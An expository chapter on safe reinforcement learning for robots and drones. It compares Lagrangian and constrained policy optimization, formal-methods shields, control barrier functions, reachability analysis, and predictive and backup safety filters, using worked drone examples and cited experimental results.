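To update the policy, the learner estimates two advantages for each action. A_R is the extra return the action brings compared with the policy's average behaviour in that state, and A_C is the extra cost. The update makes actions more likely if A_R − λA_C is positive. If a shortcut adds 3 points of return and 0.02 to the crash probability, its combined advantage is +1 when λ = 100 and −1 when λ = 200.

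Suppose the robot in the building learns this way, with a budget of 0.01, η = 1,000 and λ starting at 0. Assume that each policy update finds the best route for the current λ. The robot first takes the corridor, where its cost exceeds the budget by 0.01, so each update raises λ by 10. After 20 updates, λ reaches 200. If each update uses 100 trips, the robot will have crashed about 40 times by then. Once λ passes 200, the robot switches to the detour and its cost drops to zero, so λ falls until the robot returns to the corridor. The average crash rate approaches the permitted 1 per cent, but the final policy may crash on 2 per cent of trips or on none, depending on when training stops.

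Neural networks oscillate for a similar reason. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the multiplier lags behind changes in the policy, so the penalty is alternately too weak and too strong. One remedy adds terms that respond to the current violation and its trend, but they say it has more settings to tune and often works no better in practice.

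The lag also causes violations during training. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot roughly met its cost limit until it learned to run. Its costs then spiked before the multiplier could catch up. Starting with a high multiplier kept a simpler robot within its limit but could substantially reduce its return. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable when safety during training is crucial.

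Training in simulation avoids the physical damage, as Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) note in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. But a simulator is a model of the robot, so the claim that cost-trained learners need no model is then only partly true. Their remaining advantage is that engineers can run the simulator without calculating a safe set from it.

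### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, aims to keep every policy close to the budget during training, not only the final one. It uses trips with the current policy πₖ to estimate how small changes would affect return and cost, and then solves

maximise E[A_R] subject to J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

Here D measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones. The limit δ defines a trust region, within which the estimates should remain reasonably accurate. CPO calculates a new multiplier for every update, so it doesn't rely on an outdated one. It then shortens the step if the sampled estimates exceed a limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, CPO takes a step to reduce the cost without considering the reward.

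The estimates can still be wrong, so Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one exact update can overshoot:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε equal to 0.01, the permitted overshoot is 14. A flight on which a crash costs 1 and ends the episode can never cost more than 1, so in this case the guarantee says nothing useful.

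CPO stayed close to its limits in the 2017 experiments and generally enforced them better than the Lagrangian method. It did less well in the lane-keeping tests of Yun and colleagues, where its policies stayed within the limits in 64.2 per cent of episodes, against 30.0 per cent for a Lagrangian learner. Its worst violation in those tests was 77 m, which looks more like failed training than a policy using its full budget. Both methods also broke the height limit in the same study's quadrotor loop.

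### Zero budgets and state-wise constraints

Supporters of cost-trained learners can reply that the budget can be set to zero instead of 0.01. If costs are never negative and the expected cost is exactly zero, the probability of a violation is also zero. Oh and colleagues object to budgets that allow rare catastrophes, but they acknowledge that their own zero-failure problem is a limiting case of the CMDP. However, it is difficult to find a policy that meets a zero budget.

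With d = 0, the multiplier rises after every violation and never falls. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) shows that a large multiplier also makes the policy updates large, which destabilises training. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the multiplier grows without bound if a violation is unavoidable from some states. The drone in the earlier example, 8 m from a wall at 9 m/s, is in such a state.

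Def-MARL, the method that Zhang, So and colleagues propose, replaces the multiplier with a ceiling z on the task cost J, which measures how badly the robots perform the task. It trains the policy to minimise

max{h(π), J(π) − z}

where h is the worst constraint violation and is positive only if a violation occurs. During operation, the robots look for the smallest z at which they still predict no violation. Since z is subtracted and does not multiply anything, a large value does not magnify the updates.

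In six simulated tasks with three robots each, between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent of robots stayed safe for the entire run. In one task, a wider safety margin raised the figure from 98.6 to 100 per cent but also raised the task cost from 0.117 to 0.127. Three real drones then had to fly through a narrow corridor to cover a set of goals. The learned policy succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 for a version of MPC in which each drone planned for itself and none for a centralised version. These are strong results for a controller without a filter, but 16 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

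State-wise constraints require h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t, instead of limiting the total cost of a flight. A Lagrangian learner then needs a separate multiplier for each state, so researchers train a second neural network to supply them. This network can wrongly raise the penalty in safe states near a hazard, or lose a penalty that is still needed. The augmented Lagrangian method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues adds a quadratic penalty that takes effect as soon as a constraint is violated. Their proof that the method converges assumes that the networks can represent every function exactly and that the return and the constraints have a convenient mathematical form.

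Even a limit that applies at every step may hold only on average across flights. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), which extends CPO, states that its guarantee holds only in expectation and that violations remain possible after training.

### Tests on drones

Zhang and colleagues added a cost constraint with a learned multiplier to an ordinary collision penalty. They tested it in a simulated forest 40 m square, using a drone with a sparse laser scanner that had a range of 4 m. The constraint raised the share of flights that reached the goal without a collision from 86.7 to 96.9 per cent with 100 obstacles, and from 66.4 to 86.7 per cent with 300. Gradually increasing the obstacle density during training raised the 300-obstacle figure further, to 94.5 per cent.

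Tan and colleagues tested the choice of constraint more directly. Their simulated quadrotor knew the exact positions of four cylinders and flew at up to 1 m/s. The cost at each step was about 1 at an obstacle's surface, at most 2 inside it, and fell towards zero with distance. Instead of adding up the costs cₜ over T steps, they used a smooth approximation of the maximum:

C = (1/κ) log[(1/T) Σ exp(κcₜ)]

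With the paper's values of κ = 20 and T = 300, a flight that costs 1 on one step and nothing on the others scores 0.71. A flight that stays 58 cm from an obstacle throughout costs 0.1 per step and scores 0.1. Adding up the costs would reverse the ranking, with totals of 1 and 30.

The researchers tested each policy on the same 10,240 simulated flights. A collision did not end a flight, so a policy could reach its goal by flying through an obstacle. The task cost measures speed errors and lack of smoothness.

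| Training method | Flights with a collision | Flights that reached the goal | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 4 | 99.23% | 100% | 0.34 |
| Fixed weight of 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% | 6.76 |
| Fixed weight of 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% | 12.05 |
| Budget of 5 for total cost | 4.12% | 10.3% | 6.40 |
| Budget of 40 for total cost | 92.75% | 97.7% | 0.52 |
| Fixed penalty from an earlier drone study | 0.00% | 100% | 1.70 |
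| Smooth maximum with learned multiplier | 0.44% | 100% | 1.17 |

The learned multiplier clearly beat the fixed weights of 4, 16 and 32. Oddly, it settled at 2.29, below the fixed weight that led to collisions on almost every flight. This suggests that changes in the weight during training mattered, and that an engineer could not get the same result by fixing the weight at its final value. The fixed penalty from the earlier study was safer still, with no collisions, but its task cost was 45 per cent higher.

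The constraint still averages over flights. Tan and colleagues combine the scores from a batch of 256 flights with a much weaker version of the same formula, with κ = 5. If a tenth of the flights scored 0.71 and the rest scored zero, the combined score would be 0.30, which is within their limit of 0.35. A state-wise cost can therefore allow occasional collisions, and the learned policy collided about 45 times in the test.

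With eight obstacles placed closer together, the learned-multiplier policy reached its goal on 99.0 per cent of 2,112 flights, against 58.3 per cent for the earlier fixed penalty. But on one flight in 20, it went at least 19 cm into an obstacle. The figures for a physical drone would be worse, because the study measures clearance from the drone's centre of mass and ignores its width. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input to reduce these violations.

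The policy also flew a real quadrotor, with a motion-capture system tracking its position. In a circuit of 12 legs around four obstacles, the quadrotor reached every goal, but on one leg it went as much as 8 cm inside an obstacle's boundary.

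## Shields that allow only verified actions

A cost-trained learner finds out which actions are dangerous by taking them. A shield is a safety filter that instead limits the learner to actions shown in advance to keep a safety rule satisfiable whatever happens next. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, compute shields from a finite model of the system.

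Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that the rules a learning algorithm must obey can be simple enough to enforce even when the algorithm is very complicated. Their proof does not depend on how the learner works, so it applies from the first random action of training.

### From a written rule to a game

The engineer writes the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. "Always stay at least one metre from the wall" is such a rule. Rules can also refer to the past. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The part about closing the valve is

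G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

A program translates the rules into an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them, which here tracks how long the valve has held its setting. The system breaks a rule exactly when the automaton reaches an error state. This works only for rules whose violation shows up within a finite time. It excludes "the drone eventually arrives", because no finite flight can disprove that rule.

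The engineer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of what can happen after each action. In the tank's model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover and minimise.

The automaton and the abstraction together define a safety game. The system chooses actions, and the environment chooses any outcome that the abstraction permits. The system wins if it never reaches an error state. The states from which it can always win form the winning region, which is the maximal safe set of the model. A shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is in the winning region.

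The tank's game has 602 states. Its shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit isn't stated in the rules but follows from them. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can add 6 litres in that time, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to the forbidden level of 100.

### A drone game with 30 states

Suppose a drone is d cells from a wall, where d is between 1 and 10, and flies at a speed v of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step it changes v by at most 1, then moves v cells towards the wall. It crashes if d falls below 1.

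The computer solves this game backwards. It marks the crash states as lost, then keeps adding states from which the environment can force the drone into a lost state, until no more qualify. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the game.

In state (d=1, v=2), the drone has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing, because it can slow only to speed 1 and must still move one cell. All 29 other states are safe. From (d=2, v=2), for example, the drone can slow to speed 1, move to the last free cell and stop.

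Suppose the drone is in (d=3, v=1) and the policy proposes to accelerate. This would move the drone two cells, to (d=1, v=2). A check that looks only one step ahead finds no crash and allows the action. The shield forbids it because the drone could no longer avoid a crash from that state. The drone may accelerate to speed 2 only if d is at least 4.

So far the environment has been deterministic. Suppose a gust can push a moving drone one extra cell towards the wall. Then (d=2, v=2) also becomes unsafe, because a gust during braking would cause a crash. The drone must now be at least 6 cells from the wall to accelerate to speed 2. It moves two cells, a gust may push it one more, and it must still be at least three cells away to brake safely in a second gust. The shield enforces this distance however rare gusts are.

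### Replacement, projection and masking

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the learner, where it checks the chosen action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods and write φ(s, a) = 1 when the filter has verified action a in state s.

Action replacement executes the nominal action if φ(s, a) = 1 and otherwise executes ψ(s), a safe action that does not depend on the proposal. It can come from a fallback controller or be a random choice among the verified actions. Action projection executes the verified action closest to the proposal:

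ã = argmin dist(a, â) over all â with φ(s, â) = 1

Action masking removes the unverified actions before the policy chooses.

Suppose that in state (d=3, v=1) the policy assigns a probability of 70 per cent to accelerating, 10 per cent to holding its speed and 20 per cent to braking, and it picks acceleration, which the shield forbids. Replacement with a braking fallback stops the drone. Projection holds the drone at speed 1, the permitted speed closest to the proposal. Masking removes acceleration before the policy chooses, so the policy holds its speed with probability one third and brakes with probability two thirds.

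The methods also require different information. Replacement requires only a check of the proposed action and one safe alternative, so it suits robots with little time to compute. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, and there may be no sensible one for a choice such as whether to land or return to base. Masking requires the full set of safe actions at every step and a learning algorithm that can work with that set. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement performed best on average in two simulated control tasks.

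### Comparison with an exact optimum

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a safety violation. Every safe policy in the model, including the best one, therefore passes through the shield unchanged. The shield is the perfect filter that Oh and colleagues define, but computed for the model instead of the real robot. If a shielded agent performs worse in that model than the best safe policy, the cause must be its training.

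In the drone game, dynamic programming can find the best safe policy. Suppose the drone starts at rest 6 cells from the wall and must reach the last free cell in as few steps as possible. Without constraints, it flies at speeds 1, 2 and 2 and arrives in 3 steps, then hits the wall. The best safe policy in calm air uses speeds 1, 2, 1 and 1 and takes 4 steps. The shield designed for gusts blocks the last of these moves, from 2 cells away to 1, because a gust could push the drone into the wall, so the shielded drone never reaches the last free cell in calm air. This failure is due to conservatism if gusts never occur, but if they can occur, no safe policy can guarantee arrival.

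Alshiekh and colleagues compared learners using a simulated robot on a 15-by-9 grid. The robot had to visit two regions in order without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. Some learners proposed a single action, while others ranked three and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the optimal path. The other shielded learners had the same protection, so their worse paths came from how they trained. In the water-tank test, learners reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but sooner with one.

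These were small problems with simple learners. In a more recent drone demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues compared a shielded learner with an unconstrained one, but not with a computed optimum. A simulated drone had to deliver a package while the shield assumed that a second drone was trying to hit the first. The shielded learner never violated the safety rule, and it reached a similar reward to the unconstrained learner with much less training time.

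### Shields that permit some risk

A shield cannot give an absolute guarantee of safety when no action is completely safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore used probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event in a finite model. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the shield blocks an action if the probability of failure within h steps would exceed ε even with the safest behaviour afterwards.

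Suppose a gust hits the moving drone on 10 per cent of steps. Accelerating to speed 2 from 5 cells away leads to a crash only if two gusts come in a row, which has a probability of 1 per cent. From 4 cells away, the probability of a crash is 19 per cent, and from 3 cells away a crash is certain. With ε = 5 per cent, the shield permits acceleration from 5 cells away but not from 4.

Könighofer and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent over 20 steps on a simulated delivery drone. The unconstrained learner took the shortest and narrowest route between buildings, and the learner with a threshold of zero made a long detour. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. These two learners trained faster and earned more reward than the other two.

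However, a threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole flight. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four decisions, each between a safe action and one with a 10 per cent risk of failure. If the threshold ε is 10 per cent, the shield always permits the risky action because the drone could behave safely from then on. A policy that takes the risky action all four times fails 34 per cent of the time.

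Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield of this kind can always enforce a limit on total risk and also leave every safe policy alone. In their counterexample, the system enters one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the permitted probability of failure is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is not. The shield observes only the state that occurs, so it cannot distinguish between these policies. Permitting the fatal action in both states can make failure certain, while blocking it in either state interferes with a policy that met the limit.

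Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by making the learner commit in advance. Each state has a risk budget, and with each action the learner must assign a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, cannot exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its lowest achievable probability of failure. In the counterexample, the learner can assign 100 per cent to one state and 0 to the other, but not 100 per cent to both.

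The shield provably enforces the limit and preserves the best safe policy, provided the lowest failure probabilities are exact. With approximate values, the loss of return shrinks as the approximation improves. In four grid worlds where the highest possible return was 1, the shielded learner reached 1 or almost 1. It learned much more slowly than an unconstrained learner when the safe route required a detour, but it achieved a higher return than constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian learner in every case study.

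Heck and colleagues instead build a shield step by step from logged choices. They add a choice to the permitted set only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still stays within the limit. They tested this on two models of drone delivery, using a policy trained for reward alone and a crash limit of 20 per cent. The table gives the probability of a crash and the share of the policy's proposed actions that each shield allowed.

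| Shield | Guarantees the limit? | Crashes, 1,859 states | Actions allowed | Crashes, 87,000 states | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| No avoidable risk | Yes | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Limit on added risk per action | No | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Built from logs | Yes | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built during operation | Yes | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

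The figures in the last row are estimates from simulation, while the rest are exact for the model. In the smaller model, the limit on each action blocked nothing, and the policy exceeded the permitted risk. In the larger model, the same method allowed more actions than any shield with a guarantee and led to fewer crashes than the two shields in the last rows, but its design did not guarantee that it would stay within the permitted risk. The table also does not show how many packages arrived. This cannot be inferred from how many actions were allowed, because a shield can approve most of a policy's actions and still block the one it needs.

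### Size, missing events and imperfect sensors

A finite model grows quickly as drones are added or its grid is made finer. Two independent drones in the 30-state game have 900 joint states, and three have 27,000. Halving the cell width for each of the 12 numbers in a quadrotor's state multiplies the number of states by 4,096. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far larger models.

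Engineers make a shield practical to compute by leaving out of the model whatever does not affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did this for a version of Pac-Man by ignoring which coins the player had already collected, and the model still had more than 100,000 states. Because coins and destinations determine the reward, a model without them cannot produce the best safe policy for an exact comparison.

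The abstraction must also include everything the real system can do. Suppose the engineer computed the drone's shield for calm air, but gusts occur on 10 per cent of steps. The shield then lets the drone accelerate when it is 4 cells from the wall, where the probability of a crash is at least 19 per cent. Solving the game does not reveal this mistake. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the guarantee covers only environments that match the abstraction, so the system automatically wins if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Adding more disturbances to the abstraction makes the shield more robust but also more conservative, as the rise from 4 to 6 cells showed.

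Sensor errors cause a related problem. If the drone's distance reading may be wrong by one cell, a reading of 4 could mean 3, 4 or 5. The shield can permit an action only if it is safe in all three cases, so in calm air the drone needs a reading of at least 5 to accelerate. An exact solution would have to consider sets of possible states, and 30 states have more than a billion subsets. Könighofer and colleagues explain that practical shields for partly observed systems therefore permit a smaller set of actions that they can verify. A shield also cannot correct a vision system that mistakes an obstacle for open space.

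Some methods learn the safety information that the shield needs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model and computes the shield from it. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of future costs instead of a model. One of its proofs requires a margin in the cost budget of at least 2Δγ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the estimate. With γ = 0.99 and an error of only 0.001, the margin must be at least 0.198. If a crash has a cost of 1, that is far more than the 1 to 5 per cent risk an engineer might want to allow.

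### Proofs for continuous motion

A theorem prover can avoid the grid by reasoning about all distances and speeds at once. Könighofer and colleagues credit Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with using one in a related method called justified speculative control. The general idea is to prove that a condition guarantees safety, then use a monitor to check the condition before each action. Suppose a drone accelerates at A for a time τ and can afterwards brake at a. It can still stop before the wall if

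d ≥ v²/(2a) + (1 + A/a)(vτ + Aτ²/2)

If A and a are both 5 m/s², τ = 0.1 seconds and v = 5 m/s, the drone needs 3.55 m. At 3.2 m, the monitor rejects the acceleration, as the filter in the first section did. The check takes almost no computing time, but somebody must first find a suitable condition and prove it.

A set of rules can leave the robot with no permitted action. If a robot must never stop and never touch a wall, it has no safe action at the end of a narrow corridor. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) check in advance that a safe action exists in every state, including when the rules depend on past movements. In a navigation test, their shield enforced the rules without lowering the policy's success rate.

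Some methods called shields lack such a proof. *NavRL* (2024), a navigation system for drones, uses the term for a correction based on velocity obstacles, which are velocities that would lead to a collision.

The learner can also choose among complete controllers that engineers have already certified. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, applied this to a simulated quadcopter that had to reach a point and hover. They certified each controller with its own Lyapunov function, a measure of error that the controller reduces. But a controller that reduces one measure can increase another, so switching between individually stable controllers may still take the drone out of its safe set.

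A later paper, *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), closes this gap with a single measure for all 81 controllers. It defines V(z) = zᵀPz, where z contains the drone's tracking errors, and requires

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≼ −Q for every controller i

where Aᵢ describes how the errors evolve under that controller, and P and Q are positive definite matrices. Every controller then reduces V when the errors are large enough. For a sufficiently smooth reference trajectory, the drone cannot leave a suitably chosen set V ≤ ρ, however often the learner switches. The learner can explore at random without a filter. The proof assumes an exact model, no delay and motors within their limits, and it covers tracking errors but not obstacles.

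In 40 simulated test scenarios, the learner had an average hover error of 10.9 mm, compared with 13.3 mm for a fixed controller from the middle of the library. But in a wind of 2 m/s, the learner reached its target on time in 82 per cent of runs, while the fixed controller always did.

Tsai and colleagues also trained a learner on 81 controllers that were stable individually but had no common certificate. It flew safely under normal conditions, but with a sensor delay of 60 milliseconds it stayed safe in only 2 per cent of runs, compared with 100 per cent for the certified library. The proof does not cover delays, so it does not explain this difference. The uncertified library contained a wider range of controller settings, and the more aggressive ones may have tolerated delay less well. At 100 milliseconds, every policy failed.

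## Filters that correct continuous commands

A library of certified controllers limits the learner to behaviours that engineers prepared in advance. Control theorists usually prefer a less restrictive approach, where any policy can handle the task and a filter changes its commands only as much as safety requires. As with a shield, the guarantee does not depend on the policy, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety analysis. The filter also works with continuous commands such as accelerations or torques, so it does not need a finite list of actions.

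The hard part is deciding which commands are safe. A filter can use a barrier function, a reachability calculation, a plan computed at every step, or a simulation of a fallback controller. For the drone approaching a wall, all four can lead to the same quantity,

h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would remain after full braking. At 4 m from the wall and 5 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², h is 1.5 m.

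### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) is non-negative on the safe set, and the filter limits how quickly it may fall. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, combined such functions with optimisation that runs in real time. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists later applications to cars, quadrotors, walking robots and groups of robots. The basic condition is

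ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. If h falls as fast as this condition allows, it shrinks exponentially towards zero but never crosses it.

Let u be the drone's acceleration towards the wall. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so ḣ = −v − vu/a. Substituting this into the condition gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

At 4 m and 5 m/s, α = 1 gives a limit of −3.5 m/s², so the drone must already brake at 3.5 m/s² or more. With α = 10 the limit is +10 m/s², which is more than the drone can produce, so the filter leaves every command unchanged. Raising α therefore makes the filter act later and more forcefully.

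The filter then projects the policy's proposal onto the closest permitted command:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here the robot moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and u_nom is the nominal action. The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. With a single constraint, written as cᵀu ≥ b, there is even a formula for the answer, as Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, shows. If the proposal violates the constraint, the filter adds

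c(b − cᵀu_nom)/‖c‖²

to it. This is the smallest change that satisfies the constraint. Each further obstacle adds another constraint. With three obstacles and limits on acceleration in two directions, Rahmadiansah's solver had to check at most 29 candidate commands per step.

A robot that starts in the safe set stays there if the condition holds at every moment and the commands do not change too abruptly with the state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the quadratic program's commands avoid such abrupt changes. The function must also be valid: in every state in the safe set, at least one achievable command must satisfy the condition. The drone's h is valid because the limit on u never falls below −a while h is non-negative, so full braking is always permitted. For more complicated robots, finding a valid function takes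 most of the effort. Schoellig and colleagues note that the function found usually covers only part of the largest safe set.

The theory also assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. Suppose the drone is 3.2 m from the wall at 5 m/s, and the filter runs ten times a second with α = 10. The formula permits an acceleration of 2 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the drone is 2.69 m from the wall at 5.2 m/s and needs 2.704 m to stop, so it has left the safe set by 1.4 cm. Schoellig and colleagues give a condition for discrete steps that avoids this error:

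h(xₖ₊₁) − h(xₖ) ≥ −αh(xₖ), with 0 < α ≤ 1

With α = 1, the next state only has to be in the safe set. The first section used this rule, which limited the same drone to just under 1.9 m/s².

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis calculates the barrier function instead of asking an engineer to find one. Let ℓ(x) measure the distance to the failure set. The value function is

V(x) = maxᵤ minₜ ℓ(xₜ)

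or the closest the robot will come to failure if it uses the best possible commands from now on. The safe set contains every state with V ≥ 0. For a drone flying towards the wall, the best command is full braking, which stops it at a distance h from the wall, so V = h.

Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, describe how to compute such functions. The computer starts with V = ℓ and works backwards in time, solving an equation that has the following form without discounting:

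min{ℓ − V, ∂V/∂t + maxᵤ ∇V · (f + gu)} = 0

Either the robot is at its closest approach now, or the best command keeps V constant. In the drone example, V changes at the rate −v − vu/a. Full braking makes this rate zero, and every weaker command makes it negative. Like the safety games behind shields, the calculation can also allow for the worst gust within a stated bound.

This method finds the largest safe set, apart from errors caused by storing V on a grid. The wall example needs only 10,000 grid points for 100 distances and 100 speeds. For a full quadrotor model, the grid becomes impractically large, as it does in dynamic programming. Once V has been computed, however, the filter only has to look up its value and slope.

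*Physical AI* (2026) describes a minimally restrictive filter, which accepts every command while the system is inside the safe set and switches to a safety controller at the boundary. If the drone coasts towards the wall at 5 m/s, this filter does nothing until the drone is 2.5 m away, where h = 0, then brakes at 5 m/s². It interferes as little as possible with the task, but leaves no room for delay and changes the command abruptly.

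Dallas and colleagues use a variant that acts more gradually. It multiplies future distances by a growing factor:

V_γ(x) = maxᵤ minₜ e^(γt) ℓ(xₜ)

The factor is always positive, so it does not change which states are safe. But it lets the value fall at a limited rate when the state is away from the boundary, so the filter can use V_γ as a barrier function in a quadratic program.

### Predictive safety filters

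A predictive safety filter does not need a large safe set in advance. At each step, it looks for a plan that begins with a command close to the policy's proposal and ends somewhere safe:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_nom‖²

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 and x_T ∈ S_f

The function g contains the constraints, T is the number of steps in the plan, and S_f is a small control-invariant set. The calculation resembles MPC, but its objective does not include the task. If the policy's command can start an acceptable plan, the filter passes it unchanged. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applied the idea to racing, where a car loses time if the filter intervenes too early.

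For the drone, S_f could contain every position in front of the wall at zero speed. The drone can slow by only 2.5 m/s during a half-second plan, so the filter would limit its speed to 2.5 m/s, even far from the wall. A two-second plan raises the limit to 10 m/s. Using all states with h ≥ 0 as S_f would remove this limit, but an engineer would first have to find h.

The guarantee rests on reusing the last plan. After the robot executes the first command, the remaining commands are still a valid plan for reaching S_f, and a local controller can keep the robot there. The solver therefore always has at least one acceptable answer, provided the first step had one and the model is right. To allow for bounded model errors, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, describe a version that predicts a set of possible states at each step:

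Xᵢ₊₁ ⊇ {f(x, uᵢ) + w : x ∈ Xᵢ, w ∈ W}

W contains every error that one step can add, and every state in every set must satisfy the constraints. If each step can add 1 cm of error to the drone's position, a plan without corrections needs an extra 10 cm of clearance by the tenth step.

This method must solve an optimization problem while the robot is running. Schoellig and colleagues explain that the problem is a quadratic program if the model and constraints are linear. Otherwise it is nonconvex, and a solver may find only a locally optimal plan. Such a plan still keeps the robot safe if it satisfies the constraints, but it may change the command more than necessary.

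A safe plan can also leave the robot stuck. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) combined four learned policies for a simulated car, one for each of four parking spaces. An ordinary predictive filter tracked whichever manoeuvre had the highest weight. In 50 scenarios where a wall blocked the side that the policy initially preferred, the car never reached a space when this filter planned two seconds ahead. Jun and Joa replaced the single target with a cost function that is low near any of the four manoeuvres, so the filter could redirect the car. Across 100 scenarios, half of them without the wall, the car parked in 99 and never collided.

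### Backup filters

A backup filter simulates one fixed fallback controller instead of searching for a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. Model predictive shielding simulates the policy for one step and then the fallback controller. If the simulated robot reaches a known safe set without a violation, the filter accepts the policy's command. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

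The quality of the fallback controller determines how conservative the filter is. Suppose the drone flies toward an obstacle at 5 m/s and the filter checks it ten times a second. If the fallback is full braking, the filter can wait until the drone is 3 m from the obstacle. A gentler fallback that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 4.2 m to stop, and the drone travels another 0.5 m between checks. The filter must then take over at 4.7 m, even though the drone could brake harder.

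A backup CBF uses the same simulation to construct a barrier function:

h_B(x) = min{minₜ h_C(φₜ(x)), h_S(φ_T(x))}

where φₜ(x) is the state after t seconds of fallback control, h_C measures the margin to the constraints and h_S the margin inside the final safe set. With full braking as the fallback and distance as the margin h_C, the smallest margin to the wall along the trajectory is again d − v²/(2a). The filter then solves a quadratic program, so it can make small corrections instead of switching to the fallback. But it needs a constraint for each of many points along the simulated trajectory, and it has to calculate how the current command would affect all of them.

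Both designs can intervene when the policy would have been safe, because they ask whether the fallback would work now or one step later. The third design, gatekeeper, looks for the longest time the policy can continue before a switch:

T* = max{T_S ≤ T_H : following the policy for T_S and then the fallback is safe}

If T* is positive, the policy stays in control. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, and possibly more.

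The backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper were tested on a simulated robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway came through repeatedly, moving faster than the robot, and the fallback controller drove the robot into a pocket at the side. The policy kept control on 29 per cent of steps with the backup CBF, 55 per cent with model predictive shielding and 88 per cent with gatekeeper. Only gatekeeper let the robot reach its goal, because the other filters kept sending it back to the pocket. The average computing time was 10.3 milliseconds for the backup CBF, 1.3 for model predictive shielding and 10.9 for gatekeeper, but checking gatekeeper's switching times in parallel reduced its time to 1.3 milliseconds.

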